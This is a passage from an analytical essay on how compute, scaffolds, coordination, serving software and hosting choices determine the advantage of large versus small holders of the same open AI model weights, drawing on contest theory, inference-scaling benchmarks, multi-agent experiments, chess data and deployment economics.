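These equations keep aA² − bB² constant during the battle, so an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. An army that outnumbers its opponent ten to one fires ten times as many shots, and each of its hits removes a ten times larger share of the opposing army. The smaller army therefore needs 100 times the quality to match it. If 100 fighters meet 10 equally good ones, the larger side loses about 10 fighters under the linear law and, on average, half a fighter under the square law.

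Two sides with the same weights start with the same a and b. The smaller side would have to get any quality advantage from something else, such as a better scaffold or inside knowledge. It can also try to divide its opponent. Under the square law, a force that fights ten groups of its own size one after another needs ten times their quality, compared with 100 times if it fights them all at once.

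Lanchester's laws fit AI less directly than Tullock's formula, because a copy that loses an argument can still take part in the next one. Lanchester's laws apply where fighting uses up resources such as drones, hacked accounts or human staff hours. Scam calls resemble the linear law because each call ties up one caller and one person answering. A drone swarm that can concentrate on one target after another is closer to the square law, as is a crowd of automated accounts that floods one newsroom and then the next. Searching independently for a flaw that the other side also wants to find first is closer to Tullock's contest with m = 1.

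### How many researchers one problem can use

These contest formulas assume that the larger side can put all its copies to work. On a single research problem it may not be able to. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out in 1967 how much a job speeds up when only part of it can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and N is the number of workers. If s is 5 per cent, the university group's 50 copies finish a job 14.5 times as fast as one copy. The company's 6.25 million copies finish it about 20 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of copies. If s is only 0.1 per cent, the university's copies finish 48 times as fast and the company's 1,000 times. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many real problems contain long chains of steps that no parallel machine can shorten. Its examples include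 simulating some physical systems and making decisions that depend on the results of earlier ones.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses Amdahl's law alongside two other results. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Fifty copies form 1,225 pairs, while 6.25 million form about 20 trillion, so the company could not let every copy talk to every other.

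In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to research done by AI. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice. More researchers therefore help only as far as the work can be done in parallel.

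Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. He gives the example of a robot factory, which will not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

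He identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that experiments take time, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them, although faster chips would. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell adds that copies of today's models share the same biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

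His main concern is whether AI that improves AI will lead to an explosion, meaning ever faster progress. He describes three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models hold, and an explosion happens whenever they predict one.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
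3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell does not compare a rich holder of an AI model with a poor one, but his analysis applies to them. In the first case, a company can keep adding researchers and use them all. In the other two, more and more of its copies have nothing useful to add to the same line of research, and its lead over a smaller laboratory stops growing in proportion to its chips. This limits the scale view in the race to invent better technology, where its supporters expect the number of copies to matter most.

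Nobody knows how tight the limit is. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that 100 times as many AI researchers would make software progress about four times as fast, with a range from twice to 16 times. The central figure depends partly on a penalty for working in parallel, for which Forethought knew of no good evidence. It also holds the computing power for experiments fixed. If the richer side also had 100 times as much of that, its pace would be about 16 times higher under the same model. Trammell objects to any formula of this type that has no ceiling, because a large enough number of researchers could then produce any speed.

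Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. This could be because large numbers of researchers get in each other's way or because the remaining problems are harder, and the historical data do not show which. Trammell proposes to distinguish the two effects by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time.

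Someone who downloads a model also gets AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens when the number and ability of researchers grow but the computing power for experiments does not. If researchers and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and machinery in American manufacturing, progress could become at most about six times as fast. Forethought thinks the true limit is probably above 30 times, because able researchers could design smaller and better experiments, and because the manufacturing data cover only small changes in the mix of labour and machinery.

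A comparison in the same note supports the quality view. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of an average one. Under Forethought's central assumption about parallel work, a laboratory would need about 390 times as many average researchers to get the same effect. A better set of weights, once public, gives every holder that kind of improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) qualifies this with a model in which more capable AI raises the ceiling on what research can achieve, but researchers approach the ceiling only as their effective computing power grows.

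Investment in coordination could restore much of the value of running many copies. Trammell expects AIs doing research to be far easier to organise than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs directly. He expects a large one-off jump followed by slower gains, since improving coordination is itself a research problem with the same bottlenecks. Early tests also suggest that coordination helps. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), groups of cooperating agents kept improving after agents working alone had nearly stopped. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also found gains from teams, at a much higher cost, and leaves open how anyone would manage thousands or millions of agents.

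Better coordination benefits whoever has more copies than current methods can use on one problem. Suppose that limit is 1,000 copies. The university group uses its 50 and the company uses 1,000, a 20-fold gap, although the company could also run another 6,249 projects of the same size. If someone then publishes software that can coordinate 100,000 copies, both sides can download it, but the group still has only 50 copies, so the gap on that one problem grows to 2,000-fold.

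## Experiments that give one model more compute

Researchers can test what extra chips are worth by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only how much they run it. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

There are three main ways to use the extra compute. One copy can work for longer, which lets it reason through more steps, run its code, read the error message and try a different fix. Many copies can attempt the same task separately, and someone keeps the best result. Copies can also work as a team, sharing what they find or dividing up the task. Extra chips do little to speed up a single run, so the company's advantage over the university group is mainly that it can run more attempts and bigger teams.

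### Repeated attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a set of real software faults to fix. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each, counting a fault as fixed if any attempt succeeded. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent in a single attempt, so a weaker model overtook stronger ones by making more attempts.

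The chance of being fixed on each attempt must have varied widely between faults, and for many it was close to zero. If every fault had had the same 15.9 per cent chance, 14 attempts would have fixed about 90 per cent of them, but 44 per cent remained after 250 attempts.

The 56 per cent counts a fault as fixed if any of the 250 attempts worked, but a user benefits only if they can identify a successful attempt. Software tests and proof checkers can do this automatically, and Brown and colleagues found that in fields with such checks, the extra solutions translated directly into better results.

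### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the broadest experiment of this kind. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models are closed, but the experiment compares each one with itself at different compute budgets. The five main benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations, scored against doctors' criteria).

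Every model used the same simple scaffold. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which covered both what the model read and what it wrote. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run stopped if another model judged three in a row to be equivalent. In half the runs the model was told each answer's score, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

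| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain from the larger budget (points) | Success with one long run | Success with ten short runs sharing the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
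| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The FrontierMath figures rest on only twelve problems, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as its average size.

The software benchmarks gained little in this comparison because testers already allow large budgets for them. The gain is larger from a lower starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. In the formula of the worked example, a 25 per cent gain from ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1, or about 0.2 if AISI means percentage points. Both are far below the illustrative 0.7. But a benchmark score counts every task equally, and the tasks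 that a model solves only at high budgets may be worth much more than the rest.

The HealthBench results support the quality view more clearly. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the models could use 625 times as many. On this evidence, a hospital that can pay for a few thousand words of reasoning per question gets answers as good as those a much richer user gets by running the same model for longer. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different scaffold or a better grader might reveal gains that did not show up in their tests.

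Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Better models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens. This fits the worked example, in which better weights made extra compute more valuable.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

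AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, and 78 cyber tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If the exponent applies to human time, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

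Token use rises faster than this in AISI's rounded examples. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. These examples fit better if human time grows as the 0.7th power of tokens, which means a task ten times as long needs about 27 times as many tokens.

If each of the university group's 50 copies writes 50 tokens a second, an invented but plausible speed, together they write 216 million tokens a day, enough for seven of the largest runs in the main experiment. A task that takes a person a week and a model a billion tokens would occupy the whole server for nearly five days. The group could take on one such project at a time, while the company could take on 125,000. So the main AISI experiment, apart from the cyber tests, mostly covers token budgets that a small holder can reach.

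The link between human time and tokens is weaker for any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks and found that experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. Of the tasks experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. AISI covered a wider range of task lengths and used only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, which both make a trend easier to see.

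### Why checking matters

Like Ord, AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work. An agent repairing software can run the program, see that it still crashes and change its approach, so each further round of tokens uses new information. In a medical conversation, the model gets no signal that its advice is wrong, so more reasoning may only elaborate the same mistake.

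The two feedback conditions tested part of this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its success rate by 25 percentage points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16 points with feedback and 13 without, perhaps because the model could already run the code itself. Without feedback, between 92 and 100 per cent of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench stopped because the model kept repeating an answer, so a larger budget would rarely have helped.

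Longer runs barely raised scores on HealthBench, but making ten separate attempts raised them by 28 points. The ten-attempt score counts a success if any attempt scored above a threshold, and identifying that attempt required the benchmark's scoring guide. A doctor with ten different answers and no scoring guide would still have to decide which to trust. Within single runs, models often gave a good answer on HealthBench and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another model choose among the answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

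A holder with a reliable test can therefore get more from a modest server than a richer holder without a test gets from many chips. For example, a manufacturer can try each proposed repair on a real machine, but someone predicting how a merger will turn out in five years has no such test.

Even with a reliable score, long runs eventually become a poor use of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* gave agents up to 100 million tokens on tasks where they could see their score. After about 38 million tokens on a shape-packing puzzle, starting a new run became more productive for Kimi K2.7 than continuing the old one. Splitting 100 million tokens among three runs would be expected to beat one long run about 82 per cent of the time, and splitting them among ten would do so about 89 per cent of the time. This may be because an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon.

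In programming contests lasting ten to fourteen days, the strongest human contestants kept improving. In a reconstruction of one contest, the agents levelled off within three days, and the ten best people later overtook them. So skilled staff who can tell when to change approach may be worth more to a small holder than additional tokens.

### Teams that help and teams that hurt

Dividing the same compute among several agents can make results better or much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and total compute the same. The best kind of team did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind did 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up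 the recipe, placed the materials and finished, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Other experiments with equal budgets had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. *PACE* (2026) cites tests in which agents that debated an answer often did no better than a simple majority vote.

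These experiments show how to divide a fixed budget. A company with idle chips can instead give every agent in a team as much compute as the single agent had, but adding agents can still reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on logic tasks fell by 27 per cent when the number of copies of Llama 3.1 70B rose from one to eight. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, which is consistent with Brooks's argument about pairs of workers.

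Copies of one model also tend to repeat each other's work. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number stays below a fixed limit, however many agents are added. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that mixing different models delays the point at which more agents stop helping. Someone with a small server could download several open models and might learn more from three that disagree than from dozens of copies of one.

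*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* is the most useful experiment for comparing small and large holders. It ran up to 100 copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours each on twelve automatically scored tasks. On all four tasks that included teams this large, a single team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten did 8 to 30 per cent better than one team of 100 on those four tasks. Averaged over all twelve tasks, the ten teams did 27 per cent better than 100 agents working alone.

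The paper explains this with a simple approximation:

expected best score ≈ average score + spread × √(2 ln N)

N is the number of independent attempts, and the spread is the standard deviation of their scores. The last term grows slowly with N, so the best of a very large number of attempts is only moderately better than the best of a few dozen. More exactly, the best of the university group's 50 attempts should be 2.2 spreads above the average, and the best of the company's 6.25 million about 5.2.

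On one of the tasks, classifying points in a network, a single agent averaged 52 out of 100 with a spread of about 12. The group's best attempt should score about 79. The formula puts the company's best at about 114, which is above the maximum, so the company would reach 100 well before it used all its chips. A team of ten agents averaged 79. If the group organised its 50 copies into five such teams, it could expect a best score of about 89, closing nearly half the gap between 79 and 100 without any more chips. The company could also use teams, but it would gain little on this task.

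Team members in this experiment shared notes on a common forum, and adding a manager to assign the work made the results worse. But the best structure depends on the job. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, a lead agent had to rebuild programs that it could run but whose code it could not see. Adding agents kept helping when they explored a program's behaviour before anyone wrote code, but adding agents to write or test code stopped helping beyond about four, partly because the lead had to combine a growing number of separate files.

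Much larger groups of agents have produced important results, though without a controlled comparison. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from a group with about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed insights between groups. They did not try a single agent, so nobody knows how much the number of agents contributed. *Avalon-M1* also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, in teams of one to 100 agents. Scores kept rising as the teams grew, but by less and less.

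### The same player with more time

Unlike most benchmarks, board games have an opponent. Researchers can give both players the same program and vary only how long each can compute.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. Tullock's contest with m = 1 gives the same odds. Jones noticed that the result resembles a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, but thought this might be a coincidence.

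Jones also varied how far each network searched ahead during play. Ten times as much training let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, which is close to the trade-off Ord later proposed for language models. For any one network, the benefit of searching further follows an S-shaped curve and eventually flattens.

Chess players have had something like open weights for years, since anyone can download Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project, reports 1,000 games between two copies of an older version, one with eight times as much thinking time. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a gain of 218 Elo points. Using eight processor threads instead of the extra time gained 179 points, about 82 per cent as much.

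The weaker side hardly ever won but avoided defeat in 44 per cent of the games. A draw would not be enough for a start-up trying to take customers from the company, but it may be enough for a hospital resisting a price rise.

Extra time matters less as a chess program improves. In *time odds matches*, a 2021 set of tests, several programs played against themselves from a base of about one second per move. The scores below count a draw as half a win, and the last column gives the corresponding value of m, the decisiveness measure in Tullock's formula.

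| Program | Advantage in thinking time | Score of the side with more time | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (weakest) | 2 times | 67% | 1.0 |
| Stockfish 11 | 2 times | 63% | 0.7 |
| Stockfish 14 (strongest) | 2 times | 55% | 0.3 |
| Stockfish 14 | 16 times | 67% | 0.3 |

The chess program Fruit needed twice its opponent's time to score 67 per cent, while Stockfish 14 needed 16 times as much for the same score. Strong programs make few mistakes that lose a game, so 84 per cent of Stockfish 14's games at double time were draws, compared with 39 per cent of Fruit's. By contrast, newer language models in AISI's tests gained more from extra compute on hard tasks than older ones did. This may be because top chess programs often reach the best possible result, whereas AISI's harder tasks still left room for improvement.

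Better software can also replace a lot of thinking time. In *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 is about level with Stockfish 17 in fast games when Stockfish 14 has six times as much time. In slower games it was still behind with eight times as much, and the page estimates that it would need 16 times as much. Once both players download version 17, neither has that advantage.

Chess leaves out much of what happens between organisations. Both players face the same board and have to play, whereas a newspaper can choose which company to investigate and a hospital can change supplier. Benchmark tasks stay the same however often agents attempt them, but an opponent that learns of a method can copy it or prepare for it. No controlled experiment here used more than 100 agents, so any claim about how millions would behave on one side is an extrapolation. People and institutions also set the pace of many contests.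 A newspaper's model might find the decisive document in an hour, but the paper could still wait two years for a court to let it publish.

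## The software and skill needed to turn weights into a working system

In the experiments with equal weights, somebody had already set the model up. A downloaded file of weights does nothing until a program loads it onto chips, and an agent needs several more layers of software.

Suppose the newspaper wants an agent to go through its leaked accounts. A serving engine loads the weights, turns the reporter's request into tokens in the format used in training, and runs the model one token at a time. The scaffold acts on the output. If the output is a request for a spreadsheet, the scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to the conversation. It stores notes on what the model has already processed, because the archive is too long for one conversation. It can also check, for example, that every figure in a summary appears in the accounts. The newspaper may fine-tune the model, training it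 a little further on the newspaper's own examples. Its staff have to keep the machines running, monitor the agent and notice when its answers are wrong. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, concludes that all these layers, together with the model, shape an agent's behaviour.

A fault in one of the layers can look like a fault in the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024. A limit of 256, which is a more plausible mistake than eight, gave 52 per cent. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode switched on, the 256-token limit gave 8.4 per cent, because the reasoning used up the allowed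 tokens. Verma also reports that Pape and colleagues ran one reasoning model on five serving engines and found that its mathematics score varied by 16.6 percentage points. Part of this variation came from default settings that a user could correct, and part from small numerical differences caused by methods that speed up serving.

### Why busy servers write cheaper tokens

To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. For a single user, fetching the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that fetching takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds. The chip then generates 50 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle 99.5 per cent of the time.

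If 100 users send requests at once, the chip can use each group of weights it fetches for all of them before fetching the next. The arithmetic takes 10 ms, but the chip does it while fetching, so each round still takes 20 ms and every user still gets 50 tokens a second.

| Users at once | Fetching weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
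| 1 | 20 ms | 0.1 ms | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 ms | 5 ms | 50 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 20 ms | 20 ms | 50 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 20 ms | 40 ms | 25 | 10,000 |

Up to 200 users, serving each extra one takes almost no extra chip time. *Minions* (2025) puts this threshold above 100 simultaneous requests for most models and hardware, and notes that a cloud company can combine requests from many customers while the owner of a single device usually can't. Someone who runs many agents can fill more of a batch than someone who asks one question at a time. The university group's 50 copies would make a batch of 50, which in this example reaches a quarter of the chip's maximum throughput.

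Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 experts and send each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. When the model is writing for 256 users at once, each of the 256 experts receives eight tokens on average, so the chip does very little arithmetic each time it loads an expert's weights. Giving each expert 200 tokens takes 6,400 users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each token of a conversation takes up about 70 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, 6,400 conversations of 5,000 tokens need more than 2,200 GB, too much for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB.

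DeepSeek solved this by spreading the experts over many servers. If 72 chips share the model, each holds only a few experts per layer and has more memory left for conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from the users of all 72 chips, so each time its weights are read from memory, they are used for more tokens. But tokens have to travel to the chip that holds the right expert and back, which requires a fast network and software that keeps the chips busy with other tokens in the meantime. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so engineers keep extra copies of the busy ones.

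For LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the team behind SGLang, a free serving engine, ran DeepSeek-V3 on twelve servers with eight H100s each. With the experts spread over nine servers, each server generated 22,282 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as in a simpler set-up where every two servers ran their own copy of the model. LMSYS attributes the gain largely to batches four times as large, and estimates the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens.

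A holder with only one server cannot use this method, however good its engineers are. If the company gets 5.2 times as many tokens from each chip as the university group does, its 125,000-fold lead in chips becomes a 650,000-fold lead in tokens, so counting chips alone understates the gap on models of this kind.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, when its service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost $87,072, which implies an average of about 1,800 chips and about 1,070 output tokens a second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues write that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card, can run the whole model at nearly 20 tokens a second.

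So a private owner could run the same model almost as fast as DeepSeek's customers could, but only for one conversation at a time. DeepSeek's average chip generated about 54 times as much text as that whole server. If the chip cost $25,000, the price implied by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama, DeepSeek got about 20 times as much text per dollar spent on chips. A doctor with an occasional question would hardly notice the difference, but a charity that wanted to read a million contracts would.

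Newer hardware may be increasing the advantage of size. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, at 8 cents per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 racks, which link 72 chips, and at $1.19 on H100s, both at 40 tokens a second per user. Newer chips account for part of that difference, but few hospitals can buy such a rack, and fewer have enough demand to use it fully.

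Small users can get most of this advantage by sharing. Many companies host open models, combine requests from all their customers, and sell access by the token. *Inference economics of language models* compared hosts' prices with the cost of renting chips for two Llama models and found markups in 2024 appeared to be less than twofold. The newspaper can therefore buy tokens at close to the large company's cost, as long as it doesn't mind a host seeing the leaked accounts.

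### How serving know-how spreads

In 2025 DeepSeek published important components of its serving software and a description of the system, but not the whole engine, citing limited resources and infrastructure constraints, according to Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech*. Outsiders rebuilt most of the rest within about two months. The team behind SGLang, one of the two main free engines, came within 7 per cent of DeepSeek's measurements, though partly by simulating features the team had not finished. The team behind vLLM, the other engine, later reported 2,200 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's H200.

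In October 2026 DeepSeek published its whole inference engine, DeepInfer. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that DeepSeek also released the component that prepares requests for its official service and promised to publish serving code for future models. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the licence is permissive and that the engine also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

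The live figures published with this release show the value of another technique, caching. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, probably because agents send the growing record of their work back to the model at every step. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the system had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of those tokens, so it processed only about 2,800 new ones per request. Each chip could take in 26,000 new tokens a second, or 930,000 counting the stored ones. Caching needs storage and careful software but no large fleet of chips, so a small holder whose agents work through long tasks can also benefit.

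New models keep creating new work for engineers. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured how fast DeepSeek V4 Pro ran after its release in April 2026. SGLang and vLLM worked on Nvidia's chips from the first day, but on AMD's MI355X the free software gave each user only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers then replaced one slow component after another and raised total output more than a hundredfold in 26 days. Part of the gain came from moving the experts' weights from 8 bits to 4, the format DeepSeek had published them in. On Nvidia's B200, where performance started much higher, software alone raised output by about 1.7 times in six weeks.

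A university with AMD chips that downloaded V4 in April would have got almost no use from it. By late May, it could also have downloaded AMD's improvements without doing any of the work itself. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning the model took thousands of engineering hours, and report that most of the resulting improvements went into the shared code of SGLang and vLLM. The teams behind both projects have founded companies that each raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and chip makers' employees also contribute to the code. Free software, like the weights, depends on sponsors who have their own reasons to pay for it.

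The same release included a failure that money did not prevent. Nvidia's engine, TensorRT-LLM, contained a component built for models with an internal width of 4,096, while V4 Pro's is 7,168. At first the engine stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that caused the error but did not add support for the larger width, so the engine ran but produced corrupted text. Nobody noticed for a week, and Shan and colleagues eventually supplied the fix. A hospital using that engine could easily have concluded that the model was bad.

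### When hosts serve different versions

A small user can avoid this work by buying tokens from a host, but the host then decides how to run the model. The host can cut costs by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), and a customer who sees only the answers may never find out.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, with the weights Meta had published. The text from some services differed more from the original model's than a different model's text would have. Only two of the companies disclosed changes that could alter the output. While testing agents for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that services that pass requests to several hosts could supply differently compressed versions under one name.

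The same open model can perform meaningfully differently depending on which service runs it. *Token Arena* (2026) tested 19 services that offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, or about three of its 30 questions. The least efficient service used an estimated 6.2 times as much energy per correct answer as the most efficient.

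A hosted model can differ from the original without being worse. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of a small Llama model and found that some departed from the reference much more than others. Heavy compression can cause this, but so can a harmless change in how the host formats the conversation. Short tests may also miss real faults. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how far hosts strayed from the original model and found little detectable relation between that distance and accuracy on a standard set of science questions. They recommend their measures particularly for auditing long agent tasks. An agent builds each step on earlier ones, so a small early deviation could spoil hours of work.

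Customers of an open model can at least check what they are buying. The university group can run the published weights on its own server for a few hundred prompts and compare the answers with the host's, which customers of a closed model can't do without the weights. This check gives customers a modest form of countervailing power and requires only one server and somewhat careful statistics.

### The same model in different scaffolds

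Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts, scaffolds and methods of choosing among several answers. For each, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and they expected that a wide range of people could make such improvements.

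By Ord's rough rule of thumb, a fivefold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and a twentyfold increase has about the same effect as a 70-fold one. A good scaffold on eight chips could therefore match a poor one on 80 or more. However, the estimates come from 2023 models, and some of the methods work partly by using more inference.

Later experiments kept the model the same and changed the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs with models from 2025. On two benchmarks, they compared task-specific scaffolds with a general-purpose one. The task-specific scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of real software faults from SWE-bench, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in research papers. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the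 24 comparisons, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from extra spending.

The best scaffold also depends on the model. On a benchmark of website tasks, Anthropic's models did better with one browsing scaffold and OpenAI's with another. Cost varied far more than accuracy. One combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two combinations used different models as well as different scaffolds, but the gap in cost suggests how much a small holder of weights can waste on a poor combination.

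Even very small changes can help. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested two versions of an agent that differed in one instruction. The second version encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of its goal and told it to carry on, without giving any advice about the task. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, this raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out. In a set of mazes, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.2. The improvements used more tokens, and the experiment could not separate the effect of better organisation from that of extra inference.

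On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the same instruction helped slightly in some cases and hurt slightly in others. This may be because developers have trained their models heavily on such work, so the models need less guidance. Many agents are also available for these tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds on one Terminal-Bench leaderboard, among them the open-source programs OpenHands, Codex CLI and Aider. Some commercial scaffolds also accept open models. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek says V4 works with Anthropic's Claude Code.

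### How long a lead in know-how lasts

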